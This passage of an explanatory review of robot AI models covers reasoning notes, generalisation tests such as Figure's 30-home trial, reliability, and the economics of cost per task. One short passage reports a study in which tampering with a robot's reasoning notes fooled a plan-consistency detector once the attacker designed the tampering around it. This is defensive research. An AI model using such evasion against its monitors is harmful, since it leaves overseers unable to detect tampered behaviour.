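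The larger saving comes from checking the robot less often. In RoboThink, Opus 5.5 checks the robot after each of the first three short sequences of movement and then after every fourth, and each correction applies until the next check. A successful attempt took 55 seconds, compared with just over two minutes for either model acting alone. Each attempt used about 8,000 tokens, compared with 1.2 million for Astra alone. With Opus 5.5, the price per attempt fell from $0.52 to $0.13. The robot stood still for about eight seconds at each check, so it spent most of the 55 seconds waiting.

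### Does a robot's written reasoning drive its movements?

Some vision-language-action models write down their reasoning before they move. They might name the objects in view and the next step, then use this note as part of the input for producing movements. If the note steers the arm, a person could correct the robot by editing the note. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

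Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this by altering the new note that DeepThinkVLA writes before every ten movement commands. They ran 600 simulated attempts per condition on ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene. In one condition, they left the instruction correct but swapped the object named in the note. A robot told to turn on the stove, with a note about a cream cheese box, picked up the box. Swaps like this cut success by 20.8 percentage points.

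In another condition, the instruction named the wrong object, and the researchers supplied the note that the model would have written for the right one. The correct note recovered 47.8 points of the lost success but left the robot 38.0 points short of its normal performance, so it restored a little over half of the roughly 86 points lost to the wrong instruction. The note influences the movement, but the model also keeps following the instruction.

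The influence is narrow, however. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), which reviews this line of work, the part of DeepThinkVLA that produces movements responds to object names in the note but hardly to the order of steps, spatial terms or whether its wording is coherent. Trinh, Azam and colleagues also found the largest effects where language alone determines the goal. In most other LIBERO scenes, the picture already shows which job to do.

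Three of the same researchers then asked whether writing notes makes a robot sturdier. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, added heavy noise to the camera images of three models:

| Model | Reasoning before it moves | Success with clean images | Success with noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written notes | 93.0% | 92.7% |
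| RD-VLA | Repeated internal calculation, with no text | 89.2% | 14.8% |

DeepThinkVLA's resistance to noise doesn't seem to come from its notes. When the researchers turned off the notes, its success under noise changed by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. They add that the model was never trained to work without notes, so the comparison is imperfect.

The researchers also tried to use the notes to detect tampering, with software that checked whether the movement matched the stated plan. It caught simple tampering almost perfectly but did no better than guessing when an attacker designed the tampering with the check in mind.

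Foutter and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between explanations and driving in self-driving models. One person compared a driving model's explanations of 200 scenes before and after training by trial and error. The planned path often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model to give explanations that matched the scene and were consistent from step to step. It responded to rare situations 1.6 times as well as a leading model. Faithful reasoning may therefore be most useful where a robot has few examples to copy, although the researchers created these rare situations by editing images.

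Reasoning seems to help when it chooses the next step for a separate policy. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a small multimodal model to reason in words and then instruct a fixed policy that pushes eight blocks into patterns on a simulated table. When they removed the reasoning from the trained model, its success at making a V shape fell from 69.2% to 20.3%. That drop overstates the benefit, since a model trained to reason may perform badly without it. A fairer comparison is with a version trained to give instructions without reasoning, which reached 40.9%.

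The reasoning version also did better on all five patterns that neither version had trained on, by about 4 to 14 points, but it still formed a rectangle only 6% of the time. Earlier studies found that written reasoning helps mainly during training, by teaching the model to pick out relevant information, and adds little when the robot is working. The block tasks may differ because they require keeping track of progress over many steps.

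If the benefit does come mainly from training, a robot doesn't need to write out its reasoning while it works. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes writing at every step as the largest computing load in running such models, and proposes doing all the reasoning in training. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds that the reasoning a model learns from has to be accurate and relevant to the next movement. Making it longer or more detailed doesn't help by itself.

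Words may also be the wrong medium for planning movement. "Put the cup in the box" covers dozens of short movement sequences and contains little about the next half-second. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) therefore had a model reason in lists of numbers instead, and checked during training that a second copy of the model could use them to predict good movements. On two real robots, the model completed parts of tasks more often than π0.5, by 40.4% on one and 26.3% on the other. As with Helix, a person can't read those numbers. RD-VLA, which collapsed under camera noise, also reasons without text, and we won't know whether this newer design is sturdier until someone tests it the same way.

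### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Astra surprised many roboticists. According to Williams, it was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models, and a robot arm it controlled painted a convincing picture of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible to have one large model" that both reasons and moves very well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will "just take over everything", because it is too slow and reacts too little to sudden changes. Haoxiang You of Yale said that it was currently not very useful but that its abilities had shocked people.

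Benchmark results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra scored 26.9% over all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, while the best trained policy in their comparison scored 19.3%. On tabletop tasks for a humanoid with jointed hands, Astra scored 19.0% and the best trained policy 60.5%. A workshop with an unusual job and simple grippers could reasonably try a general model before recording any demonstrations, but a company that needs a robot to turn screws all day doesn't yet have a reason to do so.

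Zhang and Shen may disagree less than it appears. A single large model that reasons and moves well could still have trained on robot data. It would then be a very capable vision-language-action model, and the companies that own such data would keep their advantage. The stronger claim is that general models will learn to move well without robot data. Progress from July to November makes that more plausible for picking things up and putting them down, but the experiments so far don't support it for tasks in which the robot has to keep changing its grip.

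Speed is a separate obstacle, especially for legged robots. Williams expects general models to help develop robots in the meantime by producing simulated environments and training data for specialised policies. If a later general model can unscrew a bottle cap without robot training, the main reasons to keep those policies will be speed, cost and less dependence on an internet connection.

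## Working in places the robot has never seen

The trained policies that beat Astra at folding and gripping had usually practised those tasks, often in the same simulated scene. A robot that folds towels well on one table may fail if the table is 10 cm higher, the lamp is yellower or the towels are thicker. Generalisation is the ability to keep doing a task when something differs from the training examples. A simple way to measure it is the generalisation gap:

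gap = success rate in places like those in training − success rate in new places

If a robot succeeds 95% of the time in its training kitchen and 30% of the time in the kitchen next door, its success rate drops by 65 percentage points.

For a robot that has learned to fold towels, the change could be any of these:

- **New object:** it has practised on white bath towels and gets a striped tea towel.
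- **New layout:** the room is the same, but the basket has moved and a chair is in the way.
- **New building:** furniture, floor, lighting and room to stand all change at once.
- **New instruction:** someone asks it to sort the towels by colour, which it has never done.
- **New robot body:** the policy moves to a machine with longer arms, different cameras or another kind of hand.

A robot can be good at one of these and poor at the rest. A picking arm bolted beside a conveyor belt handles new objects all day but always works in the same building.

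A robot that can work in only one place is useful to only one customer. If a robot needed 20 hours of demonstrations in each new home before it could fold towels there, the company would have to pay for those hours with every sale, however well the robot folded afterwards. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which introduced the model of that name, ranks generalisation as the biggest challenge in robotics, above agility and dexterity.

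### Tests that reuse the training scenes

Many published success rates are poor evidence of how well a robot will work in a new place. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLab* that popular benchmarks such as LIBERO train and test policies in nearly identical simulated scenes. A policy can therefore do well by memorising roughly where the plate is, even if it couldn't find a plate anywhere else.

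Overlap between training and test scenes can greatly inflate a policy's score. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of familiar scenes and 28% of new ones. If nine out of ten test scenes repeat the training scenes, its score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 28, or about 88%, and a reader would think the robot is dependable.

RoboLab, a benchmark designed mostly by researchers at NVIDIA, tests robot policies in scenes that can't have been in their training data. The policies have learned only from DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots, and are tested on 120 simulated tasks in which an arm picks things up and puts them somewhere. An AI model can also propose new scenes, such as a messy counter, while a physics simulation checks that nothing falls over, so the benchmark can grow as policies improve.

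π0.5 completed 28.0% of its attempts and did best of the five policies tested. Its predecessor π0 completed 5.0%. Even on the tasks classed as simple, π0.5 managed only 29.7%. Some of its failures may come from the simulator, since computer-generated pictures differ from camera images, although Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab results correlate with those of real-world tests. The low scores also don't mean the tasks are impossible for current AI, since Astra completed 49 of 50 attempts on ten of the simpler ones.

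RoboLab also records mistakes that a success rate doesn't show. One attempt counted as a success, but a household would probably call it a failure because the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put in an orange that nobody had asked for.

### Where generalisation comes from

Some of a robot's ability to work in unfamiliar places comes from pictures and text. A multimodal model is trained on images of many sinks, so a policy built on that model has a good chance of recognising a sink it wasn't trained on. RT-2 showed that this knowledge helps a robot choose what to do but doesn't teach it new movements. The knowledge should therefore help most with new objects and instructions, and least with a new robot body.

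Varied robot data can teach a model more of the movement it needs. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on web images, recordings from several kinds of robot, and about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. It then took the robot to homes that were not in the data and gave it general instructions, such as "wipe the spill" or "put the dishes in the sink". The model broke each instruction into smaller steps and produced the movements for them. Physical Intelligence stresses that this takes generalisation at several levels, from picking up an unfamiliar spoon by its handle to knowing that dirty clothes belong in a laundry basket and not on the bed.

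The company also varied the number of training homes. For those chores, performance in new places rose with the number of homes, and at about 100 it came close to that of a policy trained in the test location itself. Even performance at that level may be too low, and π0.5 often made mistakes, both in choosing steps and in carrying them out.

Recording robots in 100 homes is slow and expensive, but people already do chores in every home. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (December 2025), Physical Intelligence added videos of people to the training data and treated the human as one more kind of robot, whose hand movements the model had to predict. In one task, the robot data covered only putting eggs into cartons, and the human videos added sorting them by colour.

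The human videos added little after narrow robot training, but after training on enough different scenes, tasks and robots, they nearly doubled performance in situations that only the videos covered. The researchers think that broad training leads a model to form similar representations of a hand and a gripper doing the same job. If so, human video makes robot data more useful, but a company with hardly any robot data can't simply use video instead.

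Walking may be an exception. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned from human video alone to navigate cluttered rooms in response to conversational requests. Getting to the fridge depends mostly on what a camera can see, while opening its door also depends on how hard the robot pulls.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure went much further with human data in Helix 2.5, the model it released in September 2026 for its Figure 03 humanoid. Earlier versions could unload dishwashers and sort packages, but Figure had trained them on data from the places where they would work (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). This time, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots do chores there "without any new training", according to its founder and chief executive (Adcock, 2026). It also released four hours of video.

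The new part is Index, Figure's collection of data on human activity. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, together adding about 35 minutes of experience every second. That is roughly 350,000 hours a week, or about four hours per contributor.

Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed Korean account of the test, describes how Figure prepared the robots:

1. It trained a model on Index alone, starting from random weights.
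2. It trained that model further on each of three chores, using examples recorded elsewhere. This produced three separate policies.
3. It froze the three policies and used the same ones in all 30 homes.

"Zero-shot" therefore applies to the homes and the objects. The robot had practised tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed, but had never seen these rooms or the particular toys, towels and bedding in them. An AI model and then a person checked that the test objects didn't appear in the examples of the chores. The robot used the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home.

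Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels in no particular arrangement and messed up the bed. The robot got no credit for a partly finished job. It failed if it ran out of time, with a limit of one minute per toy and three per towel, or if someone had to step in for safety. Park gives these results:

| Chore | What the robot had to finish | Without Index | With Index |
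|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the policies without Index, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

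The two sets of policies had the same design, training settings, chore examples and test conditions. Only the earlier training on Index differed, so Index is very probably the reason for the nearly sevenfold difference. The Chinese report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) describes the evaluation as blind, which should mean that the scorers didn't know which policy they were watching, but Figure ran the test itself.

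The 30-home comparison used a weak baseline, however. The policies without Index started from random weights, so they learned only from the chore examples. Few companies would build a robot that way. Figure's own previous model, Helix 02, started from a trained vision-language model, but the comparison included no policy of that kind. It shows that pretraining on human data is far better than no pretraining, but not whether it is better than pretraining on images and text.

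Helix 2.5 inherited no knowledge from a multimodal model, so its success is evidence that robots can learn to work in new places, but not that better reasoning about images makes this possible. The result fits the view of Figure's rival Generalist that enough data about movement can make such knowledge unnecessary.

Another possible worry is that Index contained a lot of towel folding. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the data, so Figure probably didn't build Index around the test. But 1.9% of a single week's contributions at the current rate would be about 6,700 hours, two-thirds as much as all the robot data behind π0, so the model may still have seen a lot of towel folding.

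### What 56% would mean in a household

If the robot did each chore once a day at the measured rates, it would leave the bed unfinished two or three mornings a week and toys lying around four evenings a week. Assuming that failures at one chore don't make failures at another more likely, it would finish all three chores on about one day in six, so someone would have to check its work every day.

The strict scoring understates how well the robot performed individual movements. Tidying had the lowest score, probably because it gave the robot 13 to 15 chances to fail. If each toy was equally difficult, a 40% success rate for the room means about 94% success per toy. The same calculation gives about 89% per towel. A parent might be happy with a robot that puts away 13 toys out of 14. The 56% average doesn't separate such near misses from attempts in which a person had to stop the robot for safety,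 and a family would care more about that difference than about the average.

Figure averaged 14 attempts per home across the three chores. A family can't tell from the 56% average success rate how well the robot would work in its own home. The robot could succeed about half the time everywhere, or do very well in some homes and almost always fail in others.

The chores were also fairly forgiving. Dropping a toy or towel does no harm, unlike dropping a glass, and the robot had no liquids or hot pans to deal with. It was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that four towels took more than five minutes in the demonstration video, though tidying a room took only about a minute and a half. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show flats.

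The same article reports two objections from people in the industry. Tony Zhao, head of Sunday Robotics, a household-robot company that competes directly with Figure, wrote that useful work is generalisation plus reliability. His company had reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved a single garment, so the fairer comparison is with Figure's 89% per towel, and by that measure Figure's robot still failed about 12 times as often. Sunday's result doesn't show how its robot would do in Figure's 30 homes.

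Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and called the result proof that learning by imitation can't generalise. By generalisation he means that a system succeeds every time in a new place. Under that definition, a robot that fails 44% of the time in a new place hasn't generalised, even if it fails just as often in its own training room. The word is more useful for describing how much worse a robot performs in a new place than in the room where it was trained.

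That difference may be small for Helix 2.5. Figure compared it with a Helix 02 policy trained on the same task in the place where that policy was tested. 腾讯科技 reports that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much task data. If that holds for all three chores, most of the remaining failures come from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliarity of the homes. Training in more homes would then prevent few of those failures, and the robot would need better grips, better recovery from mistakes or more practice.

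Figure's answer is more data. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and measured how far each model's predicted movements were from the correct ones. The error fell smoothly with every doubling of the data, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. A similar pattern persuaded AI companies to spend heavily on larger language models, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power. But nobody has shown how much reducing the error in the next movement helps a robot finish chores. A slightly smaller error could prevent many failures or hardly any. Repeating the 30-home test with all four models would have measured the effect.

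### Moving to another body

Figure used the same model of robot in every home in its test. A policy is tied to its robot because the same movement needs different joint angles on a longer arm, and a camera mounted elsewhere captures a different image.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples. Parada writes that this works even when the new robot has a very different shape, different sensors and a different number of joints. The demonstrations used machines from Dexmate and Trossen, as well as the SO101, a cheap arm popular with hobbyists. The model carries skills from one robot to another using what the company calls motion transfer, which it introduced with an earlier model. If each example takes a minute to record, one person could record 200 in a little over three hours.

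This could save a small robot maker a lot, since it would no longer need thousands of hours of data from its own machine. But Parada gives no success rates and doesn't say whether 200 examples are enough for one task or for everything the model could do before. Two tabletop arms are also more alike than an arm and a legged robot. The result suggests that a model can be adapted to a similar robot with little new data, but it doesn't show whether the adapted robot would cope with a new building.

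### Do robots have far too little data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that the data shortage is much larger than most investors realise. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. By comparison, π0 trained on just over 10,000 hours of robot data, or about 14 months. Remote operation can't close this gap, because an hour of an operator's work produces only an hour of data.

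Reading time is a rough unit for this comparison because a second of video contains far more raw information than a second of reading, though much of it is repetitive. A robot that folds laundry also doesn't need the equivalent of everything a language model knows. The estimate is best read as a warning that robot data would have to grow by several orders of magnitude before anyone could expect the kind of progress language models made.

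Index adds 35 minutes of human recordings every second, or about 2,100 years of experience a year. At that rate it would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in just under half a century, and much sooner if the rate keeps rising. Goldberg doubted that video would be enough, because it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional hand movements from flat pictures. Helix 2.5 is the strongest evidence so far that human data is useful despite such losses. It doesn't resolve Brooks's complaint that such recordings leave out touch, since handling towels, toys and pillows takes little control of force.

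Simulation can produce data faster than real time, and it has worked well for walking and acrobatics. It can also supply variety quickly, as when Yang and colleagues generated realistic scenes within minutes. But contact is hard to simulate accurately. A simulated towel or bottle cap doesn't slide, bend and stick quite like a real one, so a policy can learn a grip that works only in the simulator. Simulation should therefore help more with new layouts than with delicate handling.

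Goldberg prefers to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then learn from the data they collect at work. This is also the strategy of Ambi Robotics, the parcel-sorting robot company he co-founded, and it resembles Nomagic's. Working robots record their own commands and failures, which videos of people don't contain. But they produce less data. If each of the two million picks that Nomagic's robots make every month for Zalando takes five seconds, they generate about 2,800 hours a month, compared with some 350,000 hours a week for Index. The data is also less varied, because the robots handle many new objects but work in very few new buildings.

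A company could use human recordings to prepare a robot for unfamiliar places and data from the robot's own work to make it dependable there. If success in unfamiliar homes rises steadily from 56% as Index grows, the human recordings are helping more than Goldberg expected. If the success rate stalls, more recordings won't be enough, and progress will depend on getting robots into paid work while they still fail fairly often.

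## Reliability, speed and human help: when a robot task pays

A robot that has folded one towel can do the task, and one that folds 99 out of every 100 does it reliably. Whether it is worth using still depends on how the cost of each folded towel compares with paying a person or leaving the towels unfolded. A video can prove only that the robot can do the task, but premise 4 also requires the robot to be reliable and to pay for itself.

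### Errors over many steps

Many useful jobs consist of dozens of small actions, and one bad action can spoil the whole job. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and nothing repairs a failure, then

chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 99.9% per step it finishes 95% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 99.5%. Each improvement requires the robot to make a tenth as many mistakes.

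The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a policy that drifts after an error does worse than the formula predicts. According to Physical Intelligence's web post *π*0.6* (2025), imitation can fairly easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

Robots that notice and retry failed steps can finish tasks more often than the formula predicts. Suppose the robot detects nine out of ten failed steps and can retry each of them once, with the same 99% chance of success. About 0.11% of steps then end in failure instead of 1%, and the chance of finishing the 50-step task rises from 60% to 95%. This works only if the step can still be done after it fails, as when a robot drops a towel but not when it breaks a glass.

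*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon warehouse robot that pushes goods into crowded fabric shelves. Before the robot grips an item, a separate small arm turns the item so that it will fit. That arm has to succeed only 98% of the time, because an item that it turns badly can go round again or pass to a human worker.

### Four measures of a working robot

Companies and researchers mostly use these measures:

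- **Success rate:** the share of attempts that succeed.
- **Throughput:** the number of successful tasks per hour.
- **Autonomy rate:** the share of working time, or of tasks, that the robot completes without human help.
- **Intervention rate:** how often a person has to help, per hour or per task. Some companies give the average time between interventions instead.

A robot can do well on one measure and poorly on another. *Habilis-β* (2026) compares two versions of Tommoro Robotics' vision-language-action model in hour-long simulated runs. One version had learned from demonstrations that software had sped up wherever the arm was moving through empty space. It completed 573 tasks an hour with a 79% success rate, compared with 251 tasks and 77% for the slower version. But it averaged only 39 seconds between interventions, compared with 72 for the slower version, because at similar success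 rates a robot that makes more attempts per hour also fails more often per hour. A manager who looked only at the time between interventions would choose the slower version, although the faster one needs about the same amount of help per finished task.

A robot with a fairly high success rate can still need a lot of human help. Tommoro had a real humanoid take objects from two bins and drop them into boxes moving past on a conveyor. In an hour it completed 124 tasks with a success rate of 82.7%, which means about 26 interventions, or one every two and a quarter minutes.

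Autonomy and intervention rates depend on what one counts. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the average share of time during which an intervention is under way. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, count the share of attempts in which a person takes over. In one 14-minute session with four of their robots, the trained policy finished 22 of 31 attempts (71%) by itself, and people were in control for 11% of the robots' combined time. A company could honestly describe that session as 71% autonomous or, if it ignored waiting time, 89% autonomous.

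### The cost of one task

A buyer can combine these measures with prices:

cost per task = *F*/*N* + (*k* + *w*·*a*)/*q*

- *F* is the setup cost.
- *N* is the number of tasks the robot does over the life of that setup.
- *k* is the robot's hourly cost, including the machine itself, maintenance, power and computing.
- *w* is the hourly cost of the person who helps it.
- *a* is the hours of human help per hour of robot work.
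- *q* is the throughput, counting only good units.

As an illustration, suppose a workshop wants a robot to take mixed brackets from a bin and put them in a press. The setup costs $100,000 and the job lasts for 900,000 brackets. The robot costs $8 an hour, a helper costs $25, the robot needs three minutes of help per hour (*a* = 0.05), and it feeds 150 brackets an hour. Then

100,000/900,000 + (8 + 25 × 0.05)/150 ≈ $0.111 + $0.062 ≈ $0.17

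A person who feeds 200 brackets an hour at $25 an hour costs 12.5 cents per bracket. The robot costs half that to run, but setup makes it almost five cents more expensive per bracket. The robot is cheaper only if setup costs less than about $57,000, or $5,700 for a job a tenth the size.

The next table changes one thing at a time. All costs are in cents per bracket, and the person still costs 12.5.

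| Change | Setup | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 6.2 | 17.3 |
| No human help at all | 11.1 | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| 15 minutes of help per hour | 11.1 | 9.5 | 20.6 |
| 200 brackets an hour | 11.1 | 4.6 | 15.7 |
| 75 brackets an hour | 11.1 | 12.3 | 23.4 |
| Setup costs $57,000 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| Job a tenth the size | 111.1 | 6.2 | 117.3 |

In this example, the robot could work without any help and still cost more than the person. Eliminating the last three minutes of help per hour would save only $7,500 over the whole job, so it isn't worth spending more than that to do it. If the robot needs more than about 26 minutes of help per hour, or feeds fewer than 74 brackets an hour, its running cost alone exceeds the person's cost, and reducing the setup cost can't make it cheaper than the person.

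Speed matters more when there is always more work to do. At 150 an hour, the robot takes 6,000 hours to feed the 900,000 brackets, or about three years of single shifts. If the workshop has unlimited brackets and the robot works the same 6,000 hours, a faster robot also spreads the setup cost over more brackets, and it matches the person on cost at about 207 an hour. If the job stays at 900,000 brackets, the robot would have to feed 666 an hour.

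Wulfmeier's remark that a robot needing help even once an hour is often uneconomical seems too strict here, because three minutes of help an hour cost less than a cent per bracket. But the formula counts only the minutes of help, not the time the robot spends waiting for it. If the helper takes nine minutes to arrive and one to fix the problem, the robot stands idle for ten minutes and feeds 125 brackets that hour instead of 150. If it supplies a production line, everything after it may stop too. One person can look after 20 robots that each need three minutes of help an hour, but a workshop with one robot may have nobody free to fix it.

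The formula also leaves out damage. If a robot ruins one in 200 items worth $10 each, that adds five cents per task, almost as much as the bracket robot's entire running cost. Hudson and colleagues therefore count dropped items, damaged items and wrong stock records separately from speed.

Human help includes routine work as well as rescuing stuck robots. At Amazon, one person checks incoming goods and feeds three of the robots, so *a* is at least a third even if nothing goes wrong. Each robot stows 224 items an hour, and a person stows 243. At an illustrative $25 an hour, the person feeding the robots costs 3.7 cents per item, compared with 10.3 cents for stowing by hand. To save money, the robot's other costs must therefore total less than about 6.6 cents per item. Amazon can spread a large setup cost over many items, because its workers stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand. If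 it spent $100 million on development and the robots stowed a tenth of that volume for five years, that would add only 1.4 cents per item.

A robot sometimes does a job that no worker would otherwise do. If a plant has nobody to read its gauges at night, for example, the robot's readings have to be worth at least what they cost. Their value is harder to calculate than a wage, and a buyer can easily overestimate it.

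### What visual reasoning changes

Visual reasoning can affect every part of the formula except wages. A model that handles new parts without new engineering lowers *F*, which the next section covers, and one setup that handles several kinds of bracket has a larger *N*. The model can also raise *q* by getting the robot out of stalls, lower *a* by solving problems that would otherwise need a person, and catch a failure before a bad part goes into the press.

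Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA and two US universities, built a system that tries to do the last three of these things. They gave two-armed robots four tasks, such as packing a pencil box and stacking rings on a peg. One policy does the task, and a second policy has learned to repair failures. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, watches through four cameras:

1. Before the task starts, it turns the instruction into a test for whether the task is done.
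2. As the robot works, it compares recent pictures with the starting scene and decides whether something has gone wrong.
3. If so, it names a repair, such as "push the stuck ring down", and the second policy carries it out.
4. It checks that the robot can continue. If the repair has failed, or the robot knows no suitable one, it calls a person.

The person's repair then becomes training data, so the robot may be able to handle a similar failure itself the next time.

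Before this training, the robots succeeded in 24% of trials. Further training on successful attempts and people's demonstrations raised this to 77.5%, and adding the repair policy raised it to 87.5%. The second increase was eight successes in 80 trials, some of which could be luck, although all four tasks improved. On one task, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. With only seven attempts, the true takeover rate in that round could still be as high as a third. Much of the improvement also came from a better task policy rather than from noticing and repairing failures.

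Each check by the model takes about five seconds. The bracket robot has 24 seconds per part, so stopping for one check on every part would cut its output from 150 to about 124 parts an hour. Checking while the arm moves avoids this loss, but the robot may then continue a mistake for several seconds.

A supervisor that calls for help too often also costs money. Suppose the bracket robot fails on 5% of its parts and the model checks 150 parts an hour. If the model catches 90% of failures, about one bad part gets through every 80 minutes. If it also raises a false alarm on 2% of good parts, it calls someone needlessly almost three times an hour. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* warns that such results depend heavily on the threshold at which the system asks for help. A buyer should therefore ask for the success rate and the intervention rate from the same run.

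### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence has tried to make its policies more reliable by letting them practise. Making espresso shows why copying a person isn't enough. The robot has to lock a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, into the machine. If it grips the handle at a slightly wrong angle, the basket won't go in several steps later. For the robot to learn from this failure, training has to trace it back to the grip.

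Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called Recap that does this. The policy attempts the task many times, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network then learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts count as very long ones. The researchers use those estimates to score each stretch of movement:

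advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps used

Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is 400 − 330 − 50 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If the robot has instead gripped the portafilter badly and the network now predicts 480 steps, the advantage is −130, so the grip gets a negative score even though the basket hasn't jammed yet.

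The policy then trains on all the attempts, including the bad ones, with each stretch labelled as having a positive or negative advantage. The operator's corrections automatically get the positive label. During work, the robot always receives the positive label, which steers it towards the better movements in its experience.

In Physical Intelligence's own tests, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. Success was above 90% on everything except varied laundry, which the company tested with one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. In the same tests, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours nonstop, and assembled boxes that a chocolate factory used.

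Doubling *q* from 75 to 150 in the cost formula would cut the bracket robot's running cost from 12.3 to 6.2 cents, so a machine that could hardly pay under any conditions might do so. But practice also adds to *F*. For the boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second. If all 1,920 attempts had used the full ten minutes allowed, they would have taken 320 robot hours, which would cost about $10,600 at the illustrative rates above with one person for each robot. A job with 900,000 parts could easily absorb that cost, but one with 90,000 could not.

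People still had to judge the attempts, make the corrections and reset the scene, although some tasks needed less of this work. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised throughput by 50%. Customers' recordings can help too. Physical Intelligence found that adding data from Weave's laundry robots to its training halved the number of interventions per load.

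### Safety as a cost and a speed limit

An arm strong enough to feed a press can injure someone, so a company has to keep people away from it or make it safe to approach. A fence lets the robot run at full speed, but it adds to the setup cost and takes up floor space. It also makes each intervention longer, because the helper has to stop the robot before going in.

Without a fence, the robot has to slow down or stop when someone comes near. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop, it has to start reacting while they are at least 80 cm away, plus the distance the arm travels in that time. If the bracket robot works at half speed whenever somebody is near, and somebody is near 40% of the time, it feeds 120 parts an hour instead of 150, and its running cost rises from 6.2 to 7.7 cents per part. A better policy can't recover the lost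 output, because the speed limit applies however well the robot moves.

Multimodal models are far too slow to be the safety system. One of Recova's checks takes five seconds, during which a person walking towards the robot would cover eight metres. The usual solution is a separate, simpler layer between the AI and the motors. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025), citing Sacra.com, describes a layer that turns the outputs of Physical Intelligence's models into joint commands within force and speed limits.

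Amazon's robot has similar limits. A rail system carries the arm to the right shelf while the arm is moving, and the software plans both movements together because hard acceleration can trigger a protective stop, an automatic halt. Each unnecessary stop lowers *q* and may need a person to clear it. Amazon also has the robots concentrate on the overhead shelves, which can make the work safer because the workers nearby do less reaching above their heads.

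### Which vision tasks were worth automating

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made a similar cost calculation for the US economy, but for software that looks at things without moving them. They found 414 tasks that consist mainly of looking, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. They surveyed people familiar with each task about the accuracy it requires, estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy, and compared that cost with workers' pay over five years.

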